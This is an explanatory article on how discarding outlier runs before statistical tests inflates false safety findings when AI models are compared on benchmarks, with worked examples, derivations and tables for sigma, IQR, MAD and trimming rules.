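# Does discarding anomalous runs before comparing AI models inflate false safety findings?

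## What it means to discard anomalous runs before comparing models

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as requests for help with a crime, and a method for scoring a model's responses. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so careful evaluators run each model several times and compare the averages. Some first remove the runs that look wrong. Experimenters have thrown out odd-looking measurements since the beginning of modern science, and statisticians have challenged the habit for about two hundred years (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993, *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*). One objection, important for AI safety, is that removing runs can make an ordinary statistical test show a difference between models that do not differ.

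In a hypothetical example, an evaluator runs model A ten times on a benchmark that scores the safety of each run from 0 to 100, with higher scores being safer. The scores are 52, 70, 73, 75, 77, 78, 79, 82, 83 and 86. Model B's scores are each six points lower, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple. A averages 75.5 and B averages 69.5. A t test on all twenty runs gives a p-value of 0.18, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evaluator can't report a significant difference. The evaluator then drops A's 52 and B's 46 because they look unusually low, though nobody can find anything wrong with those runs. The gap between the averages is still six points, but the p-value is now 0.02, and the evaluator concludes that model B is less safe.

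Real safety scores vary at least this much. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) also scored models from 0 to 100 over ten runs. A single run of a model with its safeguards intact was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run score, compared with an average distance of 6.4 points in the invented list.

### Why one model gives different scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually by drawing at random from likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs of the same prompt should in principle be identical.

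In practice it isn't. A server processes many users' requests together in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the leftover variation to these changes in batch size. A different batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding and occasionally gives a different token the highest score. Fixing the random seed does not help because the seed controls only the random draw, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out.

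Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much benchmark scores vary between identical runs. They tested twelve configurations, combining three models, two scaffolds (the software through which a model uses tools) and two temperature settings. They ran each configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a collection of real software bugs, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not shrink this spread and sometimes increased it.

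A small difference in wording can lead to a different outcome. In two attempts by the same model at the same bug, both at temperature 0 and with no equipment failure, the first 93 tokens were identical. At the 94th, one attempt planned to "search" for a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first went to a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

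SWE-Bench-Verified measures programming skill, but refusals of harmful requests also vary between runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts twenty times each on four small open models, using different seeds and temperatures. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts did not get the same label (refusal, partial help or full compliance) every time. Some of this variation came from the AI judge that labelled the answers, so the judge is another source of variation in a safety score.

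### What the t test does with the scatter

The t test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the two models have the same true average score and that any gap in the observed averages is luck. It then divides the observed gap by the standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that luck alone would produce. For two models with *n* runs each and a common standard deviation *s* (the usual measure of how widely runs scatter around their average), the ratio is

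t = (average of A − average of B) / (s × √(2/n)).

With all ten runs, *s* is 9.5 points, the standard error is 4.3, and t is 6 / 4.3, or 1.4. With this many runs, a gap is significant only if t is above 2.1 or below −2.1. After the evaluator drops the lowest run from each model, *s* falls to 5.1, the standard error falls to 2.4, and t rises to 2.5.

The p-value converts t into the probability that chance would produce a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis were true. A confidence interval expresses the same information in points. The 95% interval for the true gap is −3.0 to 15.0 when computed from all the runs, which includes zero, and 0.9 to 11.1 after the exclusion, which does not. A procedure for computing 95% intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repetitions.

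A false positive, or Type I error, occurs when the test rejects a null hypothesis that is true. An evaluator who uses the 0.05 threshold accepts false positives in 5% of comparisons between identical models, which is called the nominal rate. This rate holds only if the standard error is right, and the standard error depends on *s*, which shrinks when the evaluator removes extreme runs.

Standard errors are hard to get right even when evaluators discard no runs. If a model gets half of 164 questions right, its score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). Part of that error comes from which questions the benchmark contains, and rerunning the same questions averages out only the noise in the model's answers. Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), recommends comparing two models question by question, so that the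 difficulty of each question cancels out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines give standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

### Rules for deciding which runs are odd

Advice to filter before comparing is current in language-model research. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) recommends it for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text: researchers should transform the values to a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, filter out the outliers, or both. Anyone who follows such advice needs a rule. The common ones give these results for model A's ten scores:

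| Rule | Scores kept | Runs dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma rule, k = 2 | 56.4 to 94.6 | 52 |
| Sigma rule, k = 3 | 46.9 to 104.1 | none |
| IQR rule | 59.5 to 95.5 | 52 |
| MAD rule, cut-off 3.5 | 54.1 to 100.9 | 52 |
| Trimming, 10% at each end | the middle eight | 52 and 86 |

The sigma rule drops any score more than *k* standard deviations from the mean. Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, calls it the most popular rule in psychology, usually with *k* set at 2 or 3. An extreme score inflates the standard deviation, which makes that score harder to detect. Among *n* scores, none can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. For ten runs that limit is 2.85, so a 3-sigma rule will never drop any of them, however extreme the score. Even a 2-sigma rule can miss outliers when there are two of them, because together they inflate the standard deviation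 further. In an example from Iglewicz and Hoaglin, eight numbers between 2.1 and 2.6 are followed by 8.2 and 8.3, and a 2-sigma rule drops neither of the large values.

The IQR rule uses quartiles instead. Roughly a quarter of the scores fall below the first quartile (73 for model A) and roughly a quarter fall above the third (82). The distance between them, here 9, is the interquartile range. The rule drops any score more than 1.5 times that range below the first quartile or above the third. It catches outliers that the sigma rule misses, but it also drops many sound scores. Iglewicz and Hoaglin report that it flags at least one value in 19.8% of clean samples of ten from a normal distribution. At that rate, if two models each had ten sound runs, all independent, the rule would drop at least one run in more than a third of comparisons.

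The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the runs' distances from the median score. For model A, the median score is 77.5 and the MAD is 4.5. Iglewicz and Hoaglin multiply a run's distance from the median by 0.6745, divide by the MAD, and label the run an outlier if the result exceeds 3.5. The run that scored 52 gets 3.8, so it is an outlier. The constant 0.6745 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation for normal data, but *A note on detecting statistical outliers in psychophysical data* (Jones, 2019) leaves it out. For model A, a cutoff of three MADs is 13.5 points either side of the median without the constant and 20 points with it.

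Trimming removes a fixed share of the lowest and highest scores, however far they are from the rest, so every model loses some runs, even a model with no anomalous ones. As Jones notes, the experimenter has to guess in advance how many outliers there will be.

For all of these rules except trimming a fixed share, the evaluator must also choose whether to compute the limits separately for each model (an own cut-off) or once from all models' scores together (a shared cut-off). In the invented case the choice makes no difference, because a shared 2-sigma rule puts the lower limit at 52.9 and still removes both the 52 and the 46. When the models' scores are further apart, a run that is ordinary for one model can fall outside limits computed from both.

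Real runs do fall outside these cutoffs. For one configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, ten runs averaged 31.4% with a standard deviation of 1.0. The worst run scored 28.8%, which is 2.6 standard deviations below the mean. A 2-sigma rule would drop that run, reducing the standard deviation to roughly 0.4. Bjarnason and colleagues kept it and report no problem with it.

### Outliers, errors and contamination

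An outlier is a score far from the others, while an erroneous value is a score of any size that a faulty process produced. The two overlap much less than one would hope, though people treat them as the same thing. Iglewicz and Hoaglin illustrate this with twenty made-up measurements, four of them spoiled by a wrongly set instrument. One of the four was an outlier at 17.64. The other three went unnoticed because they fell between 7.36 and 7.92, as did the sixteen correct measurements.

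A valid run can also look faulty, as some runs of AI agents do. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, repeated runs of one model on one task scored from 0.000 to 0.679, although the software returned to the same state before each run. *SaaS-Bench* attributes the spread to early decisions that sent the runs down different paths, even though a score of zero would normally suggest a crash.

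So it matters why an evaluator drops a run. Exclusion by score means dropping a run because its value is extreme relative to the others. Exclusion by status means dropping it because of how it ended or was labeled, such as a crash, timeout, refusal, or cheating flag. The standards body ASTM International makes nearly the same distinction for laboratory measurements. Under its *Standard Practice for Dealing With Outlying Observations* (2021), experimenters should discard a measurement they know departed from the prescribed procedure, even if it agrees with the rest, but keep one that is merely an extreme case of ordinary random variation.

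There is less agreement about what to do when nobody knows the cause. ASTM lists rejecting the value after a statistical test as one option, but warns that dropping too many outlying values can badly understate the standard deviation. Iglewicz and Hoaglin are stricter. They would keep the value in the analysis, even when it looks like a mistake, unless somebody has clearly established the cause.

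Excluding runs by status is safe when the cause has nothing to do with the model, as with a power cut, but a status can also depend on the model's behaviour. If a model tends to time out on tasks where it would have done something harmful, dropping the timeouts makes it look safer on average than it is, and adding more runs will not correct that. Excluding runs by score can mislead even when the difference between the averages stays the same, as in the invented case, because it makes the runs look more consistent than they were.

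AI researchers and statisticians use the word "contamination" differently. In AI it usually means that test questions have leaked into a model's training data and inflated its score. The US standards institute NIST designed an evaluation programme around hidden test sets partly to prevent this, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. In statistics, contamination means that scores from a faulty process are mixed with sound ones. In the standard model, every score has the same fixed probability of coming from the faulty process. If that probability is zero, there is no contamination and every extreme score is genuine.

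### Alarm, reassurance and the exact question

A false positive on a safety measure can make a new model look either less safe or safer than the old one. If model B in the invented case is a company's new release and A is its predecessor, the second t test raises a false alarm, and the company may delay or retrain a model that is no worse than the old one. If A is the new release, the result from the same twenty numbers is falsely reassuring, and the company announces a safety improvement that never happened. When the models are truly alike and the evaluator treats them alike, the two errors are equally likely. Larsen warns of both errors when evaluators test each prompt only once.

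False reassurance is easier to overlook than a false alarm, because people usually recheck the data after an alarming result but tend to report a reassuring one in the release notes without rechecking.

The effect of discarding runs is clearest when none of the scores are faulty, although most arguments for discarding assume that some are. Suppose two models have the same distribution of scores, every run is sound, and the evaluator applies one of the rules above before running an ordinary t test at the 5% level. If exclusion were harmless, the test would find a difference about 5% of the time, but Karch cites simulations, modelled on psychological data, in which the rate reached 20%. An evaluator can set up the same situation with a real model by drawing two samples from it and comparing them as if they came from two models, a check that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition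 Drift in Language Models* calls a null test.

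## Theory: why the test rejects too often after clean scores are trimmed

Dropping one run from each model left the gap between A and B at six points and cut its standard error from 4.3 points to 2.4. A smaller standard error might be justified for an average of runs near the middle, since they vary less than runs in general. The problem is how the evaluator decides where the middle is.

Suppose the evaluator decides before the first run to discard any score below 55 or above 95, for either model. If the two models are identical, the remaining scores of each are a random sample from the same truncated distribution. This distribution is narrower than the original, but the standard deviation of the remaining scores describes its spread correctly, so the t test reports a false difference about 5% of the time, as it should.

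The sigma, IQR and MAD rules compute their limits from the same scores they filter. If ten runs of model A happen to average two points above its true score, a 2-sigma window centred on that average also sits two points too high. It keeps high scores that a correctly placed window would drop and drops low scores that such a window would keep, and both errors push A's average further up. If the runs happen to average too low, filtering pushes the average further down in the same way. Filtering with cut-offs computed from the same scores therefore amplifies chance error, and the ordinary standard error, which is right for a fresh random sample, does not account for this.

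*Valid Inference Corrected for Outlier Removal* (2017) uses the term "detect-and-forget" for removing a point as an outlier and then computing intervals and t tests as if it had never existed. The paper's corrected intervals extend further towards the removed point, because that point may have been sound. They hardly differ from the ordinary intervals when the outlier is too extreme to be mistaken for a good value. Clean scores contain no such outliers, so any score a rule removes from them is an ordinary one from the tail.

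Keeping an extreme run usually carries less risk of a false positive than removing it. Wisler (2026) shows this in *Outliers (typically) cannot cause type I errors in one-sample/paired t-tests* for tests on a single list of numbers, such as the question-by-question differences between two models. An extreme value raises the average, but it also raises the standard deviation. As the value moves further out, t approaches 1 whatever the other numbers are, and a t of 1 is far from significant. If ten differences average one standard deviation above zero, the eleventh value that would raise t the most lies only 0.9 standard deviations above that average, and any value further out gives a smaller t. Wisler finds that a lone outlier can produce a significant result only with about 15 or more values and an average effect of at most half a standard deviation. However, outliers left in the data can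 hide a real difference, so an evaluator using a safety benchmark may miss that a model has become worse.

### The size of the error for normal scores

For normally distributed scores and a sigma rule with own cut-offs, the inflation has an exact large-sample formula. Measure every score in standard deviations from the model's true average. Let φ(k) be the height of the normal curve at *k* and Φ(k) the share of the curve below *k*. Two quantities do the work:

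p = 2Φ(k) − 1

c = 2kφ(k)

The first, *p*, is the share of sound scores that a correctly placed window keeps. The second, *c*, measures how strongly the filtered average responds when the window moves. If both limits move up by a small amount δ, a share φ(k)δ of the runs enters at the upper edge, each about *k* above the true average, and an equal share leaves at the lower edge, each about *k* below it. The sum of the kept deviations, divided by the total number of runs, rises by 2kφ(k)δ, which is cδ, so the average of the kept runs rises by cδ/p. With a 2-sigma rule, *c* is 0.216 and *p* is 0.954, so each point of chance error in the unfiltered average adds 0.23 points to the filtered one. The estimated standard deviation also varies by chance, but an error there widens or narrows the window equally on both sides and does not shift the average.

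The filtered average therefore misses the true one by

(M + cδ) / p

where δ is now the error of the unfiltered average and M is the average deviation over all *n* runs, with every run outside the correctly placed window counted as zero. The variance of δ is 1/n. The variance of M is (p − c)/n, because p − c is what remains of the normal curve's variance when the tails count as zero. The covariance of the two is also (p − c)/n: a run's deviation times its filtered deviation is its square if the run stays and zero if it goes. Putting these together gives

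true variance = [(p − c) + 2c(p − c) + c²] / (np²).

The ordinary formula takes the variance of the survivors, which is (p − c)/p, and divides by their number, np:

assumed variance = (p − c) / (np²).

That would be the right answer if the window were correctly placed. Dividing the true variance by the assumed one leaves

ratio = 1 + 2c + c²/(p − c).

Everything after the 1 comes from the movement of the limits.

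For *k* = 2, the ratio of true to reported variance is 1.495, so the true standard error is 1.22 times the one the evaluator reports. The same factor applies to the standard error of the difference between two identical models, because it applies to both averages. A difference of 1.96 reported standard errors is therefore only 1.60 true standard errors. A normal variable is at least that far from zero 10.9% of the time, more than double the nominal 5%.

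About half of this comes from the reported standard error shrinking and half from the average becoming less precise. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 runs, and single runs have a standard deviation of 9.5 points. The plain average has a standard error of 0.95 points. After a 2-sigma filter, the software reports a standard error of about 0.86, but the filtered average's true standard error is 1.05.

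Economists filter regressions in the same way, and *A Simple Robust Procedure in Instrumental Variables Regression* (Jiao, 2026) derives the correction they need. Instrumental variables regression is more elaborate than a comparison of averages, but the paper's limiting results match those for ordinary regression, and a plain average is the simplest case of ordinary regression. With cut-offs of 1.645, 1.96 and 2.576, Jiao finds that the reported variance needs multiplying by 1.884, 1.531 and 1.155 respectively, which matches the formula above. Jiao lists three faults in the usual calculation: it underestimates the spread of the errors, ignores the lost precision of the filtered estimate, and divides by the number of observations kept instead of the number collected. The last fault makes the standard error larger, but not by enough to cancel the other two.

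The correction can matter in practice. Acemoglu and colleagues reported in 2019 that democracy raises national income, and checked the result by dropping observations beyond 1.96 standard deviations. When Jiao repeated the check with corrected standard errors, the estimated effect was no longer significantly different from zero at the 5% level.

The same argument applies to the other rules that set limits. For normally distributed scores, the IQR rule sets its limits 2.70 standard deviations either side of the midpoint between the two quartiles. The MAD rule centres its limits on the median. Both centres are noisier than the average, which adds slightly to the error. The rates below are calculated for large numbers of sound, normally distributed scores, with each model's cut-offs based on its own scores and a nominal rate of 5%.

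| Rule | Sound scores dropped | True ÷ assumed variance | Calculated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma rule, k = 2 | 4.6% | 1.50 | 10.9% |
| Sigma rule, k = 2.5 | 1.2% | 1.18 | 7.2% |
| Sigma rule, k = 3 | 0.3% | 1.05 | 5.6% |
| IQR rule | 0.7% | 1.12 | 6.4% |
| 3 MADs, without the constant 0.6745 | 4.3% | 1.58 | 11.8% |
| 3 MADs, with the constant | 0.3% | 1.06 | 5.6% |

The choice of cut-off matters much more than the choice of rule. A 3-sigma rule does little harm to clean normal scores, because it almost never drops one. The two MAD rows show the effect of leaving out the constant. Two evaluators could both write "we removed runs more than three MADs from the median" and have error rates that differ by a factor of two.

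Repeating the filter raises the false-positive rate further. The first pass shrinks the standard deviation, so a second pass often finds new "outliers", and some analysts continue until no runs fall outside the limits. Johansen and Nielsen (2013), in *Outlier Detection in Regression Using an Iterated One-Step Approximation*, analysed the point at which this sequence settles. At that point the window is centred on the filtered average, so any error in the average also shifts the limits. If *e* is the error, then e = (M + ce)/p, which gives e = M/(p − c), and the variance ratio becomes p²/(p − c)². This ratio applies when the analyst corrects the standard deviation for the filtering before setting each new pair of limits, as Jiao does. For *k* = 2 the ratio is 1.67, and the calculated false-positive rate is 12.9%. An analyst who leaves the shrunken standard deviation uncorrected drops still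 more runs, so the rate can exceed 12.9%.

Lowering the significance threshold offers less protection than one would expect. Evaluators who compare many models often lower it to 1% or 0.1% to keep false positives rare. After a 2-sigma filter, the calculated false positive rates at those thresholds are 3.5% and 0.7%, which are 3.5 and 7 times the nominal rates. A nominal 95% confidence interval for the gap between models also contains the true value only about 89% of the time. This holds whether or not the models really differ, because the filter window moves with each model's own scores.

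These numbers assume a normal distribution, which safety scores may not follow. The same argument works for other symmetric distributions. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the calculated rate is 9.6% at *k* = 2 and 6.5% at *k* = 3, so a 3-sigma rule inflates the rate somewhat more than it does for normal scores, and a 2-sigma rule somewhat less. If scores are spread evenly over a range, none lies more than 1.73 standard deviations from the centre, so with many runs a 2-sigma rule drops nothing and the rate stays at 5%. Skewed scores are harder to analyse because errors in the estimated standard deviation no longer cancel between the two sides. To correct the test after filtering, an evaluator therefore has to know the shape of the distribution. Jiao points out that the filtered data are a poor guide to that shape, because the filter has already distorted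 their spread.

### Trimming a fixed share

Trimming 10% or more of the runs from each end and then running an ordinary t test produces more false positives than any rule in the table. This happens even though trimming looks more principled than a sigma rule, since the evaluator fixes the number of runs to drop in advance and treats every model alike.

The trimming limits also depend on the sample. If an evaluator trims 10% from each end, the limits are the sample's own 10th and 90th percentiles. A run in the top tenth drops out of the average but still affects it, because it takes one of the trimmed places and so lets another high score stay in. This effect is the same size whether the run is barely above the limit or far beyond it.

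Statisticians account for this with the Winsorized variance. Instead of deleting the extreme scores, they replace each one with the nearest score that survives, and then compute the variance of the full list. Let *g* be the share trimmed from each end, so that *p* is 1 − 2g and the limit *k* is the point with a share *g* of the normal curve above it. The kept scores contribute p − c to the variance, as before. The replaced scores, a share 2g of the total, each sit at distance *k* and contribute 2gk². The two variances are

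true variance = [(p − c) + 2gk²] / (np²)

assumed variance = (p − c) / (np²)

and their ratio is 1 + 2gk²/(p − c).

Trimming 10% from each end gives *k* = 1.28, a ratio of 1.94 and a calculated false-positive rate of 15.9%. Trimming 20% from each end raises the ratio to 3.20 and the rate to 27.3%, so more than a quarter of comparisons between identical models would show a significant difference. Even trimming 5% from each end gives a rate of 10.7%.

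The test rejects too often because it uses the wrong standard error, not because the trimmed average is imprecise. For clean normal scores, trimming 10% from each end makes the true variance of the average only 6% higher than that of the plain average. A 2-sigma filter drops far fewer scores but raises the variance by 21%. Iglewicz and Hoaglin describe the loss from trimming as a modest insurance premium against the occasional bad value.

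Trimming one run at each end of Model A's ten removes the 52 and the 86 and leaves an average of 77.1. The eight remaining scores have a standard deviation of 4.4, and dividing by √8 gives an ordinary standard error of 1.55 points. The Winsorized standard error uses all ten scores, with the 52 replaced by 70 and the 86 by 83. The squared deviations of these ten scores from their average add up to 220. Iglewicz and Hoaglin divide this sum by the number of scores left after trimming times one less than that number, here 8 × 7, and take the square root. This gives 1.98 points, over a quarter more than the ordinary standard error.

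Each of Model B's scores is six points below the corresponding score for Model A, so the two models have the same standard errors. Using ordinary standard errors, t for the six-point gap is 2.73 and the p-value is about 0.016. Using Winsorized standard errors, t falls to 2.141, just short of the 2.145 needed for significance at the 5% level with eight surviving runs per model. The Yuen–Welch test is a standard way to do the Winsorized calculation.

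The same thing happens with real measurements. Iglewicz and Hoaglin analyse eleven strength measurements of gear teeth, one of them suspiciously low. The usual 95% interval for the average strength, calculated from all eleven values, is 161.8 units wide. When they trim two values from each end and use the Winsorized variance, the interval is 116.4 units wide. Applying the ordinary formula to the seven remaining values would give an interval only about 74 units wide. Trimming justifies a narrower interval here because of the low value, but about half of the reduction from 161.8 to 74 is spurious.

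### Why more runs do not help

Adding more runs does not stop the test from rejecting too often. A 2-sigma rule drops about 4.6% of sound scores, which is about five runs in 100 or 455 in 10,000. The true and reported standard errors both shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of runs, so *n* cancels from their ratio and the true standard error stays 1.22 times the reported one.

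More runs make the false findings smaller in points but no less frequent. With a standard deviation of 9.5 points and 100 runs per model, a gap of about 2.4 points is enough to be significant after a 2-sigma filter. With 10,000 runs per model, 0.24 points is enough. Evaluators can dismiss many of the false positives at 10,000 runs if they also consider whether a difference is large enough to matter, instead of looking only at the p-value.

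The outcome differs when an evaluator drops a fixed number of runs instead of a fixed share. Gress, Denvir and Shapiro, in *Effect of removing outliers on statistical inference* (2018), surveyed US medical school faculty, and a large percentage said they excluded outliers in some form. They then simulated a particularly damaging version, in which a researcher removes the highest value from one group and the lowest from the other. This changes the gap between the groups as well as the standard error. To compensate, they propose subtracting 2√(log n)/√n from t.

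That expression comes from a short calculation. The highest of *n* normal scores lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, so removing it lowers the average by about that amount divided by *n*. Removing the other group's lowest score moves the gap by the same amount again. Dividing the total by the standard error of the gap, √(2/n), gives the correction, which shrinks slowly as *n* grows. With 1,000 runs per model it is still 0.17, and an evaluator who always removed whichever pair widened the gap would get false positives in about 7% of comparisons. Gress and colleagues likewise found measurable effects with samples in the thousands.

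### What changes with ten runs

The formulas describe large samples. In simulations with 10,000 artificial datasets at each of six sample sizes, Jiao found that the theory already matched the results closely at 50 observations. AI evaluators often have ten runs or fewer, which is too few for some rules to discard any run.

The reason is the ceiling of (n − 1)/√n standard deviations on how far any score can lie from the average. It follows from simple arithmetic. Deviations from an average add up to zero, so if one run lies a distance *d* above it, the other n − 1 runs must together lie *d* below. The sum of their squares is smallest when they share the distance equally, at d/(n − 1) each. The squares of all *n* deviations therefore add up to at least

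d² + d²/(n − 1) = d²n/(n − 1).

By definition that sum is (n − 1)s², where *s* is the standard deviation. Hence *d* cannot exceed s(n − 1)/√n.

A 3-sigma rule therefore needs at least eleven runs before it can drop one. Even at eleven, where the ceiling is 3.02, the other ten would have to be nearly identical. A 2.5-sigma rule needs nine runs and a 2-sigma rule six. If an evaluator makes five runs per model and applies a 2-sigma filter to each model separately, the filter can't drop any run, so the false-positive rate doesn't change and a run ruined by a broken server stays in the average. The ceiling depends on how many scores are used to set the limits. If two models with ten runs each share a cut-off based on all twenty scores, the ceiling is 4.25, so a 3-sigma rule can drop a run.

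If two runs out of ten have the same extreme score, the same arithmetic shows that neither can be more than 1.90 standard deviations from the average, so a 2-sigma rule will never remove them. This is a problem for anyone who filters to catch equipment failures, since a failure that ruins one run can easily ruin the next in the same way.

Small samples also change the share of sound runs discarded, lowering it for the 2-sigma rule and raising it for the IQR rule. With ten clean normal scores, the 2-sigma rule drops each score with a calculated probability of 2.3%, half the large-sample share. The IQR rule drops 0.7% of sound scores in large samples, but it flags at least one value in 19.8% of clean samples of ten, so it must drop at least 2% of scores at that size. The calculated 6.4% for the IQR rule is therefore probably too low for an evaluator with ten runs per model, and the 10.9% for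 the 2-sigma rule may be too high.

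## Theory: what the same rules do to pass/fail safety results

Many safety runs have a pass/fail result, which the evaluator records as 1 if the model did the harmful thing (a violation) and 0 if it did not. Sometimes this result comes from applying a threshold to a graded score. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge scores each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and answers scoring 0.75 or higher count as harmful.

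A 3-sigma rule does little harm to bell-shaped scores because it almost never drops a score. When applied to pass/fail results coded as zeros and ones, it drops either nothing or every violation, depending on how common violations are.

### How far a violation lies from the mean

Let *p* be the share of runs that are violations. The mean of the zeros and ones is then also *p*. A violation lies 1 − p above the mean and a safe run lies *p* below it, so the variance is

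p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Dividing a violation's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives

(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p).

The safer the model, the more anomalous its violations look. When half the runs are violations, each violation lies 1 standard deviation from the mean. The distance rises to 2 standard deviations at a violation rate of 20%, 3 at 10%, and almost 10 at 1%. A violation lies more than *k* standard deviations from the mean whenever the violation rate *p* is below 1/(1 + k²), which is 20% for a 2-sigma rule and 10% for a 3-sigma rule. All violations have the same score, so the rule drops either all of them or none.

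The IQR rule has a higher threshold. If fewer than a quarter of the runs are violations, both quartiles and the interquartile range are 0, so the rule drops every violation. The change at 25% is abrupt. The NIST handbook page *What are outliers in the data?* calculates the upper quartile by interpolating three quarters of the way along the sorted list. For 200 runs with 49 violations, the upper quartile is 0 and the rule drops all 49. With 50 violations, the upper quartile is 0.75 and the upper limit is 1.875, so the rule keeps all 50.

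The MAD rule is even worse. When fewer than half the runs are violations, the median is 0 and more than half the runs equal it, so the MAD is also 0. The limits then equal the median whatever multiple of the MAD the rule uses, so the rule drops every violation and the model appears never to misbehave. When more than half the runs are violations, the rule drops every safe run and the model appears to misbehave every time.

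| Rule | Every violation goes if the rate is below | Every safe run goes if the rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma rule, k = 2 | 20% | 80% |
| Sigma rule, k = 2.5 | 13.8% | 86.2% |
| Sigma rule, k = 3 | 10% | 90% |
| IQR rule | 25% | 75% |
| MAD rule, any cut-off | 50% | 50% |
| Trimming, 10% at each end | 10% | 90% |

Trimming is the only one of these rules without a sudden jump. If 30 of 200 runs are violations, trimming 10% from each end removes 20 violations and 20 safe runs, which lowers the measured violation rate from 15% to 6.25%.

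A sigma rule can remove a larger share of pass/fail data from one end than of any other kind of data. Cantelli proved in 1928 that at most 1/(1 + k²) of any distribution can lie *k* or more standard deviations above its mean. *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) shows that only a distribution with two possible values reaches this limit. For *k* = 3 the limit is 10%, while a normal distribution has only 0.13% of its values that far above the mean. Treating zeros and ones as roughly normal is an extreme case of a wrong assumption about the distribution, which Iglewicz and Hoaglin list among the common sources of apparent outliers.

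With few runs, the thresholds shift slightly because the usual formula for the standard deviation divides by n − 1. In ten runs, a 2-sigma rule deletes a single violation but not two, so a model with one violation drops to a 0% violation rate while a model with two stays at 20%. That gap is not significant in a t test with so few runs (p = 0.17), but the same gap would be significant with a few hundred.

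### Two identical models with a 10% violation rate

Suppose two models each have a true violation rate of 10%. An evaluator runs each model 200 times, applies a 3-sigma rule with cut-offs calculated separately for each model, and compares the remaining runs with an ordinary t test. Each model should produce about 20 violations, give or take 4. The rule discards every violation if a model has 19, but keeps them all if it has exactly 20, because the n − 1 in the standard deviation formula puts each violation 2.99 standard deviations from the mean.

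A difference of one violation can be enough for the filter to produce a false finding. Suppose model A has 19 violations in 200 runs and model B has 20. Their observed rates are 9.5% and 10%, and no sensible test would find a difference. The filter removes all 19 of A's violations and none of B's, leaving A with 0 violations in 181 runs and B with 20 in 200. The t statistic is now 4.5 and the p-value is about 0.00001, which looks like overwhelming evidence that B is less safe.

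Under the binomial distribution, the chance of 19 or fewer violations in 200 independent runs is 46.6%. The chance that one model falls below the threshold while the other does not is therefore 2 × 0.466 × 0.534, or 49.8%. In these cases one model is left with 0 violations and the other with at least 20, so the difference is always significant. Both models keep their violations in about 29% of comparisons, and almost none of those show a significant difference. In the remaining 22%, both models drop to zero, leaving no difference between them. The false-positive rate is about 50%, ten times the nominal rate. If the software divides by n instead of n − 1, 20 violations lie exactly 3 standard deviations away. A rule that also drops scores exactly on the limit would then delete them, but this would only change the 49.8% to 49.3%.

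A stricter significance threshold made false positives rarer for normal scores, but it doesn't for pass/fail results. The weakest of these false differences has a p-value near 0.00001, so an evaluator who requires 0.001 instead of 0.05 still finds a false difference in half of all comparisons. Half of these false differences are false alarms about a new model, and the other half are false reassurance.

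The filtered result also looks far too certain. A model with no recorded violations has a standard deviation of zero, so the ordinary interval for its violation rate runs from 0 to 0. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson intervals because many of the violation rates it measures are close to zero, and these intervals keep a sensible upper limit even when there are no events. A Wilson interval doesn't correct for the filtering, though. For 0 violations in 181 runs, it extends only to 2.1%, far below the true 10%. For the original 19 violations in 200 runs, it extends from 6.2% to 14.4%.

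The danger is greatest near the threshold. These are exact binomial results for the same 3-sigma rule and 200 runs per model:

| True rate of both models | A given model loses all its violations | Exactly one of the two does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.7% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 8% | 82% | 29% | 67% |
| 10% | 47% | 50% | 22% |
| 12% | 16% | 27% | 3% |
| 15% | 1.5% | 3% | under 0.1% |

More runs narrow the range of true violation rates at which false differences are common. With 2,000 runs per model and a true rate of 8%, exactly one model loses its violations in fewer than 1% of comparisons. At a true rate of 10%, the false-positive rate stays near 50% however many runs the evaluator makes, because each model's observed rate is about as likely to fall below the threshold as above it.

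A shared cut-off avoids this particular error. It depends on the combined violation rate of both models, so it either removes both models' violations or keeps them all.

### Real differences that disappear

Below the threshold, the filter no longer creates false differences, but it removes real ones. Suppose model A commits violations in 4 of 200 runs (2%) and model B in 18 of 200 (9%). A t test on all the runs gives a p-value of 0.002. A 3-sigma filter discards every violation, which reduces both rates to zero. The t statistic is then zero divided by zero, and an evaluator who sees two perfect records is unlikely to look further.

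Published safety results often fall in this range. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons gets through a model's safeguards. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Applying a 3-sigma filter to the individual attempts would reduce both figures to 0% and erase the fourfold difference.

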